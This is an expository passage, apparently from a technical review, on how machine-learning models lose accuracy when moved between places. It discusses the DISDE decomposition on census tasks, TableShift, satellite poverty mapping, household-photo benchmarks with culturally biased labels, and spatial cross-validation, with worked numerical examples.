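For years, researchers usually tested this kind of work on UCI Adult, a table of incomes derived from a 1994 US Census survey. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the table to its sources and found peculiarities that limit how far its results apply elsewhere. They built new prediction tasks from US Census surveys to replace it.

Three of the tasks recur in studies of spatial shift. In the income task, a model predicts whether a working adult earns more than $50,000 a year. In the public insurance task, it predicts whether a low-income person has public health insurance. This task excludes people who qualify for Medicare, the federal programme mainly for those over 65. In the mobility task, the model predicts whether a young adult has moved house in the past year.

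Every record lists a state, so a researcher can train a model in one state and test it in another. The questionnaire is the same in every state, so a drop in accuracy is unlikely to come from columns that mean different things in different places, a common problem with hospital data. The tasks are also easy to obtain through *Folktables*, a Python package from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) used the three tasks to build 7,650 source-target pairs.

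### How DISDE divides a loss of accuracy

Suppose a model's error rate is 12% in the source and 26% in the target. To find out how much of the 14-point difference comes from X-shift, we would ideally change the mix of features while keeping their relationship to the outcome fixed, and then do the reverse. But we can compare that relationship only for kinds of people who occur in both places. If the source has no fishermen, we can't learn from its data how often a fisherman there would earn over $50,000.

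Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, get round this with a method called DISDE, short for "distribution shift decomposition". They define a shared distribution of features, which gives most weight to kinds of people who are common in both places. If p(x) is the frequency of a set of features x in the source and q(x) its frequency in the target, its frequency in the shared distribution is

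s(x) proportional to p(x) × q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)].

This is zero for any kind of person missing from either place. The method then goes from source to target in three steps. It changes the source's features to the shared features, then the source's link to the target's link, and finally the shared features to the target's features.

In a made-up example, the only feature is whether a person has a degree. In the source, 20% of people have one, and in the target 80% do. The model's error rate for people without a degree is 10% in both places. For degree holders, it is 20% in the source and 30% in the target. The formula gives a shared distribution in which half the people have a degree.

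| Features | Link to outcome | Error rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 12% | |
| Shared | Source | 15% | +3 (X-shift) |
| Shared | Target | 20% | +5 (Y\|X-shift) |
| Target | Target | 26% | +6 (X-shift) |

X-shift therefore accounts for nine of the 14 points and Y|X-shift for five, or 36%.

With dozens of columns nobody can tabulate p(x) and q(x) directly, so Cai and colleagues estimate the weights with a second model. The procedure needs labelled test records from both places and runs as follows:

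1. Measure the original model's average loss on the test records from each place.
2. Pool the records, remove the outcomes, and train a classifier to tell from the features whether a record comes from the source or the target.
3. Weight each source record by the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and each target record by the probability that it came from the source. (If one sample is larger than the other, a correction removes the effect.)
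4. Recompute the average loss in each place with these weights. The difference between the two weighted averages is the Y|X-shift part.

If the two samples in the example were the same size, the classifier would give a person without a degree an 80% chance of coming from the source. In the source sample, each person without a degree gets a weight of 0.2 and each degree holder gets 0.8, which turns the 80:20 split into an even one. A record that the classifier confidently and correctly assigns to its own place gets almost no weight, because the other place has few or no similar records.

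The two X-shift parts can suggest different remedies. Cai and colleagues tested this on models that predict employment, using shifts they constructed. When they trained only on people aged 25 or under and tested on the general population, most of the performance loss came from the last move, from shared to target features, which indicates people who were rare or absent in the training data. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were only over-represented, more of the loss came from the first move. The training data already contained the right kinds of people, and re-weighting them raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

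The percentages depend on the method as well as on the places. If the changed link in the example were measured with the source's features instead of the shared ones, only 20% of people would have a degree, and Y|X-shift would account for two of the 14 points. With the target's features, it would account for eight. The Y|X share for the same two populations is therefore 14%, 36% or 57%, depending on whether the source's, shared or target's features are used. Cai and colleagues tried other definitions of the shared distribution and found that their qualitative conclusions changed little, but those definitions all give more weight to the overlap. A reported share of 60% is best read as "a large part", and it describes only the kinds of people found in both places.

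### How much of the loss comes from a changed link?

Liu and colleagues applied DISDE to WhyShift, a testbed containing the three census tasks, records of US traffic accidents, and taxi trips from several cities. For each pair of source and target, they took the best-tuned version of XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many decision trees, and divided its loss of accuracy into the two parts. The table gives six of their cases, with the shares converted into percentage points.

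| Task and shift | Accuracy lost | Y\|X share | Lost to Y\|X-shift | Lost to X-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 16.1 | 0.0 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 13.0 | 8.6 |
| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.8 | 5.6 |
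| Income in California, young to old | 11.2 | 0% | 0.0 | 11.2 |

In all four moves between places, the changed link between features and outcome hurt predictions more than the changed features did. The same was true of the study's fifth such move, from California to Puerto Rico. The taxi result is plausible because a trip of the same length at the same hour can take far longer in a city with slower traffic. The change in features (X-shift) still lowered the accident model's performance by 8.6 points, more than the total loss between Mississippi and Hawaii.

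The last row is the shift between two age mixes of Californians described earlier. Liu and colleagues constructed it because X-shift dominated only one of their natural settings, the change over time in the insurance data. The result of 0% is also a useful check on DISDE, since all of these people live under the same state economy. A method that attributed everything to Y|X-shift would not have produced this result.

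The researchers chose the table's targets to cover a wide range of Y|X-shifts, so the table doesn't show what is typical. To find that out, they counted 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than eight points. The paper's introduction attributes 80% of these primarily to Y|X-shift. Its main text says that Y|X-shift caused over half the loss in 87.2% of them and over 60% of the loss in 70.2%. The paper doesn't explain the difference between 80% and 87.2%, but by either figure Y|X-shift usually caused most of the loss. The count leaves out pairs with smaller losses, which may have a different mix of causes. For example, ordinary demographic differences between neighbouring states can cause a two-point loss.

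The figures for individual pairs come from the 2023 version of the study. The revised version of November 2024, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), still found that Y|X-shifts were the most common kind. By August 2025 the testbed had grown to eight datasets and 172 source-target pairs.

By contrast, moving a model between demographic groups did little harm to its predictions. In each of five common benchmarks, including UCI Adult and the criminal-justice records in COMPAS, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest group by sex and race and tested it on the smallest, for example training on white men and testing on non-white women. They measured relative regret, which is the model's error on the new group divided by the lowest error that any model of the same type could reach there, minus one. If the imported model misclassifies 21% of the group and the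 best possible one misclassifies 20%, the relative regret is 5%. Relative regret was small in all five benchmarks and much larger in most of the moves between places.

Low regret means that a model trained on the smallest group would hardly have done better, so the link between features and outcome was much the same in both groups. A method that performs well on these benchmarks has therefore not been tested against a serious Y|X-shift. The model may still have been less accurate on the smallest group, which may be harder for any model to predict.

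### How a changed mix in an unrecorded group looks like a changed link

Liu and colleagues suspect that the same record goes with different outcomes in different states because the data leave out relevant variables. A photograph contains most of what a person needs to label it, but a census record omits much that affects income, such as local industry and politics. When the mix of groups changes and the records don't show group membership, the change looks like a Y|X-shift, as in the example of city and country incomes.

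Let u be the unrecorded group. The rate of the outcome among people with recorded features x is an average over the groups:

P(y | x) = Σ P(u | x) × P(y | x, u).

Suppose the second factor, the rate within each group, is the same everywhere. The left-hand side still changes if the first factor does, that is, if the mix of groups among people with a given record is different.

Take people with a degree, and suppose that 70% of those fluent in the local language earn above some threshold, compared with 30% of those who are not. In the source 95% of degree holders are fluent, and in the target 20% are. The rate of high earners among degree holders is then

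source: 0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 30% = 68%

target: 0.20 × 70% + 0.80 × 30% = 38%.

Nothing changed within either group, but without a column for fluency, a model that predicts "above" for every degree holder goes from 68% to 38% correct. DISDE would attribute the entire drop in accuracy to Y|X-shift.

Adding the missing column helps here, as it did in the city and country example. With fluency recorded, the best model is correct for 70% of degree holders in both places. The column raises accuracy by 32 points in the target but only from 68% to 70% in the source, so a developer with only source data would have little reason to add it.

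The problem arises only if the group affects the outcome beyond what the recorded features reveal, and its share among people with the same record differs between the places. Even then, retraining helps only if the best answer changes. If the rate of "above" among degree holders had fallen from 90% to 60%, accuracy would also have dropped by 30 points, but "above" would still be the best answer for all of them, so retraining on new labels for the same columns would not help.

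Cai and colleagues produced this effect with real data by training an employment model in West Virginia without the education column and testing it in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. Using DISDE, they attributed a substantial part of the loss to Y|X-shift. When they restored the column and retrained only on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. They knew which column was missing because they had removed it, but an analyst with only the decomposition would have to guess.

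The guess that some unrecorded group changed its share needs testing, because any change in a rate can be written as a changed mix of two hidden groups, one in which everybody has the outcome and one in which nobody does. The guess explains nothing until someone names the group, measures it, and finds that the rates within it are stable. Wages for the same work may really differ between two states, in which case adding columns about the worker will not remove the Y|X-shift.

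Some indirect evidence suggests that missing columns matter widely. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) compared models that used all the available features with models that used only features that cause the outcome, on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. The models with all the features were more accurate in every task, in both the source and the target. This contradicts the popular idea that models limited to causal features transfer better because causes should work the same way everywhere. *When Shift Happens* (2026) traces the result to shifts in hidden confounders, which are unrecorded factors that affect both the features and the outcome. A feature that doesn't influence the outcome can still improve predictions if it is related to an unrecorded factor that does. For instance, the language a person speaks at home may be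 a clue to their fluency, even if it has no direct effect on pay.

When no such column is available, the remaining source of information is the target itself. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* found in its large set of census pairs that even a few labelled target records could make a considerable difference.

### Accuracy on the line

A developer who can't test models in the target usually picks the one that scores best in the source. Research on image classifiers seemed to justify this. When researchers plotted the source accuracy of many models against their target accuracy, the points lay close to a straight line, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". All the models lost accuracy in the target, but those that were more accurate in the source were also more accurate there.

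Liu and colleagues checked the pattern on tabular data, using 22 algorithms with 200 settings each. They measured it by R², the share of the variation in target accuracy that a straight line through the points accounts for. R² was 0.84 for the constructed shift from young to old Californians and 0.75 for the insurance task over time, the two cases where X-shift dominated. It was much lower for shifts between places, at 0.51 for the taxi trips, 0.38 for public insurance, 0.37 for moving house and 0.04 for the accidents.

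Under a pure X-shift, the best prediction for any given record is the same in both places, so what a model learns in the source about how features relate to the outcome remains true in the target. A Y|X-shift makes some of that wrong in the target, and a model that has learned the wrong part more thoroughly does worse there.

If degree holders make up 20% of the records in both places and the link for the other 80% stays the same, a change in the link among degree holders can still reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A is right about 80% of the others and predicts "above" for degree holders, while model B is right about 85% of the others but predicts "below" for degree holders. In the source, A scores 77.6% and B 74.4%. In the target, A scores 71.6% and B 80.4%. Being more accurate on the others raises a model's score in both places, but predictions for degree holders that raise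 its score in one place lower it in the other. When many models differ in both respects, their source and target scores scatter when plotted against each other.

The size of the Y|X share is only loosely related to the weakness of the line, however. The taxi trips had the highest Y|X share, 100%, but also the best fit of any move between places. The accidents had a share of 60% and almost no fit. The fit probably depends on whether the shift changes the order of the models, and a shift can lower every model's score by the same 16 points without changing that order. So a large Y|X share is a reason to distrust a ranking from the source, but a developer can't use it to judge how wrong the ranking is.

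### Does TableShift contradict this?

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, reached conclusions that look quite different. They compared 19 types of model on 15 tasks, splitting the data by region in some and by school, type of insurance, poverty or disability in others. Source and target accuracy correlated at 0.81. The loss of accuracy correlated at about 0.7 with label shift, which they measured as the squared difference in the outcome's frequency between source and target. They found no clear relation between the loss of accuracy and their measures of X-shift or Y|X-shift.

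The correlation of 0.81 combines all 15 tasks. Some tasks are easy in both places, like predicting unemployment, where models scored about 97% in the source and 96% in the target. Others are hard in both, like predicting whether a diabetic patient will be readmitted to hospital, where the best scored about 66% and 62%. These differences in difficulty are enough to produce a correlation. The combined correlation doesn't show that source and target accuracy rise together among models for a single task, which is what Liu and colleagues measured and what a developer choosing a model needs to know. In a task on the repayment of home-equity loans, CatBoost, another program based on decision trees, scored lower than eight other models in the source (72.7% against 74.5%) but higher in the target (58.2% against 43.1%). The source test set was small enough that the difference there could be chance,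 which makes source accuracy an even worse guide to target accuracy.

Those eight identical scores also help explain the result on label shift. Different models have exactly the same accuracy when they all give everybody the same answer. Such a model is right as often as that answer is true, so its accuracy falls by the change in the outcome's frequency, here 31.4 points. In the task on lead in children's blood, all 12 models tested scored 97.1% in the source and 92.0% in the target, and the drop again matches the change in frequency. In tasks like these, the connection between label shift and lost accuracy is largely arithmetic and doesn't explain why the outcome became more or less common.

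An outcome can become more common for either of the reasons that DISDE separates. More people may have features that go with it, or people with the same features may have it more often. Gardner and colleagues use "label shift" for any change in the outcome's frequency, which they note is looser than the usual definition, so the two accounts are mostly compatible. For example, the degree holders' rate of high earnings fell from 68% to 38%. TableShift's measure would show a large label shift, and DISDE, which compares people with the same features, would show a pure Y|X-shift. Cai and colleagues point out that DISDE can also compare cases with the same outcome. If it were applied that way to the model that always answers "above", it would attribute the same 30 points entirely to label shift.

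The one remaining disagreement is about the role of X-shift. Gardner and colleagues suggest, as an exploratory finding, that the losses not explained by label shift may come mainly from X-shift. Their evidence is weak. Their measure of a changed link between features and outcomes compares numbers that a neural network computes from the features in each place. It uses no outcomes from the target, so it can't detect a Y|X-shift. Across the 15 tasks, it had a correlation of 0.99 with their measure of X-shift, so the two are hard to tell apart. Gardner and colleagues also say that such measures cannot show what caused a loss. DISDE does use outcomes from the target, so its results deserve more weight on this point.

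The two studies also looked at shifts of very different severity. Across TableShift's regional splits, performance fell by 1.25 points for income, 2.4 for food stamps and 2.6 for voting, the last with a standard error of 1.6. Liu and colleagues concentrated on pairs where it fell by more than eight. The regional models had trained on several other regions, which may make them less dependent on the peculiarities of any one local economy than a model trained only in Nebraska and then used in Louisiana.

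## Do image models trained in some places work in others?

Evidence from satellite images and household photographs only partly supports the idea that image models are less exposed to Y|X-shift than models of census records. The reason to expect less exposure is that a photograph shows most of what someone needs to label it. But a satellite image shows roofs and roads, not what a family owns, and similar roofs can go with different levels of wealth in different countries. A household photograph does show the object itself, but people in different places use different objects for the same purpose, and the available labels may fit only some of them.

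### How a model learns to map poverty

Governments and aid agencies rely on household surveys to find out where poor people live. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poverty Mapping*, say that an annual survey in one country typically costs $1.5 to $2 million, and that data are often sparse where deprivation is most severe. Satellite images cover every village, so a model that can estimate wealth from them could fill in the places that surveys miss.

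Such a model still needs surveys for its training labels. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, took theirs from the Demographic and Health Surveys, whose interviewers visit small clusters of households, each roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood. The procedure has five steps:

1. Score each household on a wealth index that runs from 0, for owning none of the listed assets, to 100, for owning all of them. The list includes a television, a car and a flush toilet.
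2. Average the scores within each cluster, which gives one number per neighbourhood.
3. Collect satellite images of the surrounding square, 6.72 km on each side, in daylight and at night.
4. Train a neural network to predict the neighbourhood's score from its images.
5. Apply the network to places that no survey has visited.

Pettersson and colleagues had labels for about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. They kept the test areas geographically apart from the training areas, because overlapping images would have inflated the result. The network reached an R² of 0.75. R² is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the true scores. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that gives every neighbourhood the average score, and negative for a model that does worse than that.

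### The WILDS satellite tests

WILDS, the collection of datasets by Koh and colleagues, includes an earlier version of this task called PovertyMap. It has 19,669 images from 23 African countries, and the test countries do not appear in the training data. The score is the correlation, r, between predicted and surveyed wealth. Researchers also compute r separately for rural and urban areas and report the lower of the two. Ordinary training gives an overall correlation of 0.78, but the lower of the rural and urban correlations is only 0.45.

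The overall correlation can be much higher than the correlation within urban or rural areas alone, because cities are richer than villages on average and are easy to recognise from above. Suppose half of all neighbourhoods are rural, with an average wealth score of 20, and half are urban, with an average of 50, and the standard deviation within each group is 12. A model that recognises only whether a place is rural or urban, and predicts the group's average, reaches an overall correlation of 0.78 but cannot distinguish a poor village from a richer one. For an aid programme that works only in villages, the relevant correlation is the one among villages. A correlation of 0.45 corresponds to about 20% of the variation in wealth (0.45 squared).

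In the other satellite task in WILDS, based on a dataset called Functional Map of the World, a model classifies the use of a building or piece of land into one of 62 categories. In 2021, Koh and colleagues reported that accuracy on the test images, which are from later years than the training images, was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, the worst region.

Images from Africa make up 2% of the training set (1,582 of 76,863) but 12% of the test set. The formula for a change of mix multiplies this ten-point increase by the accuracy gap of about 22 points, which gives a drop in overall accuracy of only about two points. The average can therefore look good while two out of three answers for African images are wrong.

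### Better networks and location encoders

Part of the improvement since 2021 has come from better general-purpose networks. A common starting point is CLIP, which OpenAI pretrained on a large collection of captioned images. In *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, Crasto and Rolf (2025) fine-tuned a version of CLIP on the WILDS land-use data. With ordinary training, its accuracy was 67.1% on average and 47.6% in the worst region, about 15 points above the worst-region accuracy of 2021.

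Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025), in *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification under Spatial Domain Shift across Geographic Regions*, also found CLIP useful. They built a new dataset to compare training methods designed for unfamiliar regions. The recent methods all performed about equally poorly, and ordinary training combined with CLIP did better than even the newest of them.

CLIP still scores almost 20 points lower in its worst region than on average. Crasto and Rolf tried to narrow this gap by telling the model where each image was taken. Earlier methods used fixed region labels such as "Africa", which group Cairo with Kinshasa but separate two nearby towns on either side of a continental border. Crasto and Rolf instead used a location encoder, which turns latitude and longitude into a list of numbers that can vary smoothly across the map. They trained the encoder simultaneously to help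 classify the image and to predict its region, with a weight of 0.2 on the second task. They needed region labels only during training.

They tested several ways of combining the location with the image. One, D³G, has a separate output layer for each region and blends the outputs according to how closely the location resembles each region. Another, FiLM, uses the location to rescale and shift the features that the network extracts from the image. The table compares these with ordinary training and with Group DRO, which trains the model to do better on the group where it does worst.

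| Method | Land use, average | Land use, worst region | Wealth, overall r | Wealth, worse of rural and urban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.1% | 47.6% | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Group DRO | 65.0% | 50.0% | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Location encoder with D³G | 66.6% | 55.8% | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Location encoder with FiLM | 66.9% | 51.7% | 0.82 | 0.57 |

D³G raised land-use accuracy in the worst region by eight points with almost no loss in average accuracy, but it hardly helped with predicting wealth. FiLM did best on wealth, but its gain on land use was only about half of D³G's. On a third dataset, of plant and animal photographs, FiLM scored below ordinary training in the worst group. A developer therefore has to compare the variants on each new task, which requires labelled data from the groups that matter.

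The coordinates themselves account for much of the gain. When Crasto and Rolf replaced them with fixed labels but kept the rest of the method, D³G's worst-region accuracy on land use fell from 55.8% to 51.7%, and FiLM's lower correlation for wealth fell from 0.57 to 0.43. This is probably because the same visible feature can mean different things in different places. A metal roof may be a sign of relative wealth in one district and ordinary in another. The coordinates add information that the image lacks, much like filling in a missing column in a census table.

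The encoder behind these results, GeoCLIP, had also been trained on photographs with known locations before Crasto and Rolf used it. D³G reached 53.1% in the worst land-use region with a simple encoder trained from scratch, so most of its advantage over fixed labels depended on that earlier training.

### From national surveys to refugee settlements

Refugee settlements are a harder test, because national surveys rarely cover them and their buildings and economies differ from those of ordinary villages. *Transfer Learning for Socioeconomic Estimation in Forced-Displacement Settings* (Ndung'u, Daoud and colleagues, 2026) took a network trained on surveys of about 1.2 million households in 36 African countries and applied it to areas with refugees and other displaced people in South Sudan, Cameroon and Zambia. Without adaptation, the network's R² was near zero or negative. Its predictions clustered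 around the average of the national surveys, although most people in the new areas were poorer.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network on surveys of displaced people and their neighbours, and tested it in regions held out of training. R² rose to 0.62 in South Sudan, 0.44 in Zambia and 0.28 in Cameroon. They also gave the network new data on the presence, height and density of buildings, so fine-tuning may not explain all of the improvement.

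A high correlation does not guarantee accurate wealth scores. In South Sudan, the correlation after fine-tuning was 0.89, which would allow an R² of up to 0.79 if the predictions were on the right scale, but the actual R² was 0.62. Correlation ignores a constant error, so a model that places every village ten points too high can still have a perfect correlation. This is a weakness of the PovertyMap score when the aim is to find places below a fixed poverty line.

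The fine-tuned network did better in map squares that touched a camp (R² of 0.66) than in other squares (0.41). Ndung'u and colleagues suggest that dwelling density and layout are especially visible in camps. But each square is larger than most camps and includes nearby host communities, so the result does not show that the network can measure the wealth of camp residents alone. The surveys are also small, covering only 608 separate map squares in the three countries before the researchers added shifted copies of some images.

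### Why rural and urban errors matter for aid

An aid agency that gives money to every neighbourhood below a poverty line needs to know which neighbourhoods are below it. Pettersson and colleagues set the line at 20 points on their wealth index. Their network's best guesses misclassified 20.1% of the neighbourhoods below the line and 13.3% of those above it. For a typical neighbourhood, a range that contains the true score 90% of the time is about 29 points wide. Around the average score, this range runs from 18 to 47, from homes with basic floors and few durable goods to homes with televisions and refrigerators.

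Errors like these can shift aid between rural and urban areas. Ndung'u and colleagues found that their network overestimated low scores and underestimated high ones, which is common when images explain only part of the variation. If a network pulls its predictions towards the average for each kind of place, a poor urban neighbourhood will score like an average urban one and miss out on aid, while a better-off village will score like an average village and receive it. Large images add to the problem in cities, since a square almost 7 km wide can contain both a slum and a rich district.

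Pettersson and colleagues propose a method that classifies a neighbourhood only when the evidence is strong enough. It excludes a neighbourhood from aid only if the low end of its predicted range is above the poverty line by a safety margin. They set the margin using surveyed neighbourhoods that the network has not trained on, so that at most 5% of the truly poor ones would be excluded. A separate margin limits the opposite error. With both limits at 5%, the method classified 69% of neighbourhoods and left the rest undecided.

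An agency can pay to survey the undecided neighbourhoods. In simulations for 17 countries, this combination delivered more aid per eligible recipient than giving to everyone or surveying everyone. But the simulations assumed that a survey cost 100 units per neighbourhood, which was the whole budget, so surveying everyone would have left nothing to give away. The advantage over a full survey would be smaller if surveys were cheap compared with the aid.

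The 5% limit applies to all poor neighbourhoods together, but may not hold for rural and urban ones separately. For example, if 1,000 neighbourhoods are below the line, 900 rural and 100 urban, the limit allows 50 wrongful exclusions. If all 50 are urban, half of the poor urban neighbourhoods get no aid even though the overall limit is met. Pettersson and colleagues say that calibrating separately for such groups could probably fix this, given enough surveyed neighbourhoods of each kind, but they leave it for future work. They also warn that the guarantee fails if the surveyed neighbourhoods do not represent the places where the agency uses the model, and recommend a small, recent survey in each new region.

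### Accuracy on household photographs

Dollar Street contains 38,479 photographs of everyday objects and activities in homes in 63 countries. The households' monthly incomes range from about $27 to $19,671, adjusted for local prices. GeoDE contains photographs of 40 kinds of object from several world regions. Researchers can use both collections to check whether a model recognises objects equally well in different homes.

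In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) tested a family of networks that match images with text. The network chose the best match for each photograph from a list of class names, without training on these collections. The table compares the large version of SigLIP 2 with its predecessor of the same size, and adds the largest version, which also used higher-resolution images. The last column gives the biggest difference in Dollar Street accuracy between any two income levels.

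| Model | GeoDE | Dollar Street | Income gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, large | 93.6% | 52.1% | 32.0 points |
| SigLIP 2, large | 94.9% | 55.2% | 31.1 points |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 95.7% | 57.2% | 28.3 points |

The new training method raised accuracy on Dollar Street by three points but narrowed the income gap by less than one point. Size and resolution helped a little more. Tschannen and colleagues also compared accuracy on GeoDE by region and found that SigLIP 2 improved it very little or not at all. The two collections use different classes, so the higher scores on GeoDE do not mean that region matters less than income.

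SigLIP 2 is better than its predecessor at recognising where a photograph was taken. Given ten examples from each region, the large version correctly identified the region of GeoDE photographs 44.4% of the time, up from 36.2%. SigLIP 2's training data included web pages in many languages, which may have helped. But a model can get better at recognising places without getting better at naming the objects in them.

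In *STAMP*, Mahbub and Biswas (2026) tested a score of the same name that measures how consistently a network responds to different images of the same class. They examined 27 networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Networks with higher scores were generally more accurate on Dollar Street and tended to have a larger absolute accuracy gap between high-income and low-income homes (rank correlation 0.75). The relative gap showed no significant trend.

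Both can be true. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80% in rich homes and from 30% to 40% in poor ones, the absolute gap grows from 30 to 40 points, while accuracy in poor homes stays half that in rich homes. The correlation for the relative gap was −0.38, just short of the usual threshold for significance with 27 networks, so a modest narrowing remains possible. Mahbub and Biswas used only 1,600 photographs, from homes with monthly incomes between $210 and $1,841. This leaves out the poorest homes in Dollar Street, where the gap may be largest.

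Newer networks have therefore become more accurate overall without closing the income gap. Neither study tested the large multimodal assistants of 2026 on these photographs.

### Different looks, different objects and unsuitable labels

A network can fail more often on photographs from poorer homes for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

Sometimes the same kind of object looks different in different places. A stove may be a steel appliance in one kitchen and a blackened metal box in another, though anyone would call both stoves. This is an X-shift, since the images change while the correct label stays the same. Training on more photographs of stoves from poorer homes should help.

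In other cases, people use different objects for the same purpose. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of sleeping, for which one household may use a Western bed, another a Nepali charpai and a third, in Malawi, a straw mat. More photographs of beds will not teach a network to recognise a mat, because it needs examples of mats and a suitable label for them.

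The labels may also reflect one culture. Dollar Street labels clay pots, cooler boxes and refrigerators all as "refrigerator", because they all keep food. A network that correctly answers "clay pot" is marked wrong. This can be a Y|X-shift, because a photograph of a clay pot is labelled "refrigerator" in one home and might be labelled "cooking pot" in another. Better recognition of clay pots would not raise the network's score, so researchers have to correct the labels or accept more than one answer.

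Unsuitable labels can create a gap in measured accuracy even when a network recognises objects equally well everywhere. Suppose it names 70% of objects correctly in both rich and poor homes, but the official label fits the object in 90% of photographs from rich homes and only 50% of those from poor homes. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the measured accuracy is 63% in rich homes and 35% in poor ones, a gap of 28 points caused entirely by the labels.

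### Labelling objects by their function

Nwatu and colleagues relabelled Dollar Street to find out how much the labels matter. For each of 270 topics, they used a language model to write a short description of the object's function, so "bed" became an object that provides a place to sleep. They also named what each photograph actually showed, using one model to caption it and another to pick out the relevant object, and corrected 1,458 of these names by hand. Twenty-one people from seven countries checked whether the functional descriptions fitted a sample of photographs, and approved 90% of them.

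On average across topics, the original label did not match the object in 38% of photographs. In one photograph from Malawi, the label was "toothpaste" and the object was charcoal, which the household used for cleaning teeth. A language model compared the labels with the objects, so the figure includes some of its mistakes.

They then measured how well CLIP matched the photographs with each kind of label. Describing objects by function reduced the gap between high-income and low-income homes by a median of six percentage points. CLIP had not changed, so this part of the gap came from the wording of the labels. The rest could come from objects that look unfamiliar, objects that are rare in CLIP's training data, or functional descriptions that still fit some homes better than others. The six points cannot be subtracted from the 31-point gap for SigLIP 2, because that gap comes from a different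 network and a different measure.

Functional labels suit some uses better than others. Someone searching a photo collection for places where people sleep wants beds, charpais and mats together, but a shop that sells beds needs to tell them apart. To tell them apart, a network has to recognise individual objects, and common datasets leave many of these out. Nwatu and colleagues searched the class lists of seven widely used datasets for the 100 rarest objects in their atlas, such as the calabash and the earthen pot. ImageNet had eight of them, Dollar Street's original labels had five and GeoDE had none, so a score of 95% on GeoDE does not show whether a network can recognise them.

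## How can a model be tested for places with few or no labels?

Developers usually estimate a model's accuracy by testing it on labelled cases set aside at random. When the cases come from different places, this can greatly overstate how accurate the model would be somewhere new. For this reason, a study that mapped African poverty from satellite images used test areas that were separate from its training areas. But a test can also be too hard if the test areas are further from the training areas than the places where the model will be used are.

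### Spatial autocorrelation and Moran's I

Places near each other tend to be alike. Neighbouring districts share employers, weather and local government, so their incomes and their forests resemble each other more than those of districts picked at random. Statisticians call this spatial autocorrelation, and they usually measure it with Moran's I. Let z(i) be the value at place i minus the overall average, and m(i) the average of z over the neighbours of i. Then

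I = Σ z(i) × m(i) / Σ z(i)².

Positive values of Moran's I mean that similar places cluster together, values near 0 mean no spatial pattern, and negative values mean that neighbours tend to differ. For example, take four districts in a row with poverty rates of 10%, 10%, 20% and 20%. Their deviations from the average are −5, −5, 5 and 5, and the average deviations of their neighbours are −5, 0, 0 and 5. Multiplying each district's deviation by its neighbours' average and adding the results gives 50. The squared deviations add up to 100, so I is 50/100, or 0.5. If the same rates alternate (10%, 20%, 10%, 20%), I is −1.

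Moran's I can also show whether a model's errors cluster in space. Ben-David (2026), in *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response*, studied the share of households that did not post back their 2010 census forms in 71,076 US census tracts, which are small, neighbourhood-like areas. A linear model used 25 characteristics of each tract, yet its errors still had an I of 0.399. If the model underestimated the rate in one tract, it probably also underestimated the rate in neighbouring tracts.

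### Near-copies in the test set

Suppose a forester measures the weight of trees per hectare on 20 plots in each of 50 forests. The forests' averages have a standard deviation of 40 tonnes per hectare, and plots within a forest vary around its average with a standard deviation of 10. A model predicts the weight from features such as rainfall and altitude, which have no connection with it but differ enough between forests to identify each one.

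In random ten-fold cross-validation, the forester divides the 1,000 plots at random into ten parts, called folds. The model trains on nine folds and predicts the tenth, and this repeats until every fold has been predicted. On average, about 17 of the 19 other plots from a test plot's forest are in the training data. A flexible model can use the features to identify the forest and predict the average of those plots. Its typical error is about 10 tonnes and its R² is 0.94. In a 51st forest, the features are useless, so the model can do no better than predict the overall average, with a typical error of about 41 tonnes and an R² of about zero.

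Spatial cross-validation avoids near-copies by separating the test cases from the training cases geographically. Blocked cross-validation makes each fold a compact area. Leave-one-region-out cross-validation uses existing regions, such as states, as the folds. Buffered leave-one-out tests one case at a time and removes all training cases within a chosen distance of it. If the forester left out one whole forest at a time, the R² would be near zero, which accurately reflects how well the model would predict in the 51st forest.

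### Forest maps of central Africa

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) found a smaller but still substantial difference in real data. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on field measurements of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries. The model used nine satellite variables and 27 climate, terrain and soil variables to predict biomass, the weight of the trees above ground, in squares 1 km wide. Measured biomass was correlated between places up to about 120 km apart.

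| Test | R² | Typical error, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 10 folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Spatial, 44 folds up to 150 km across | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the training average everywhere | – | 82.0 |

(R² here is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass.)

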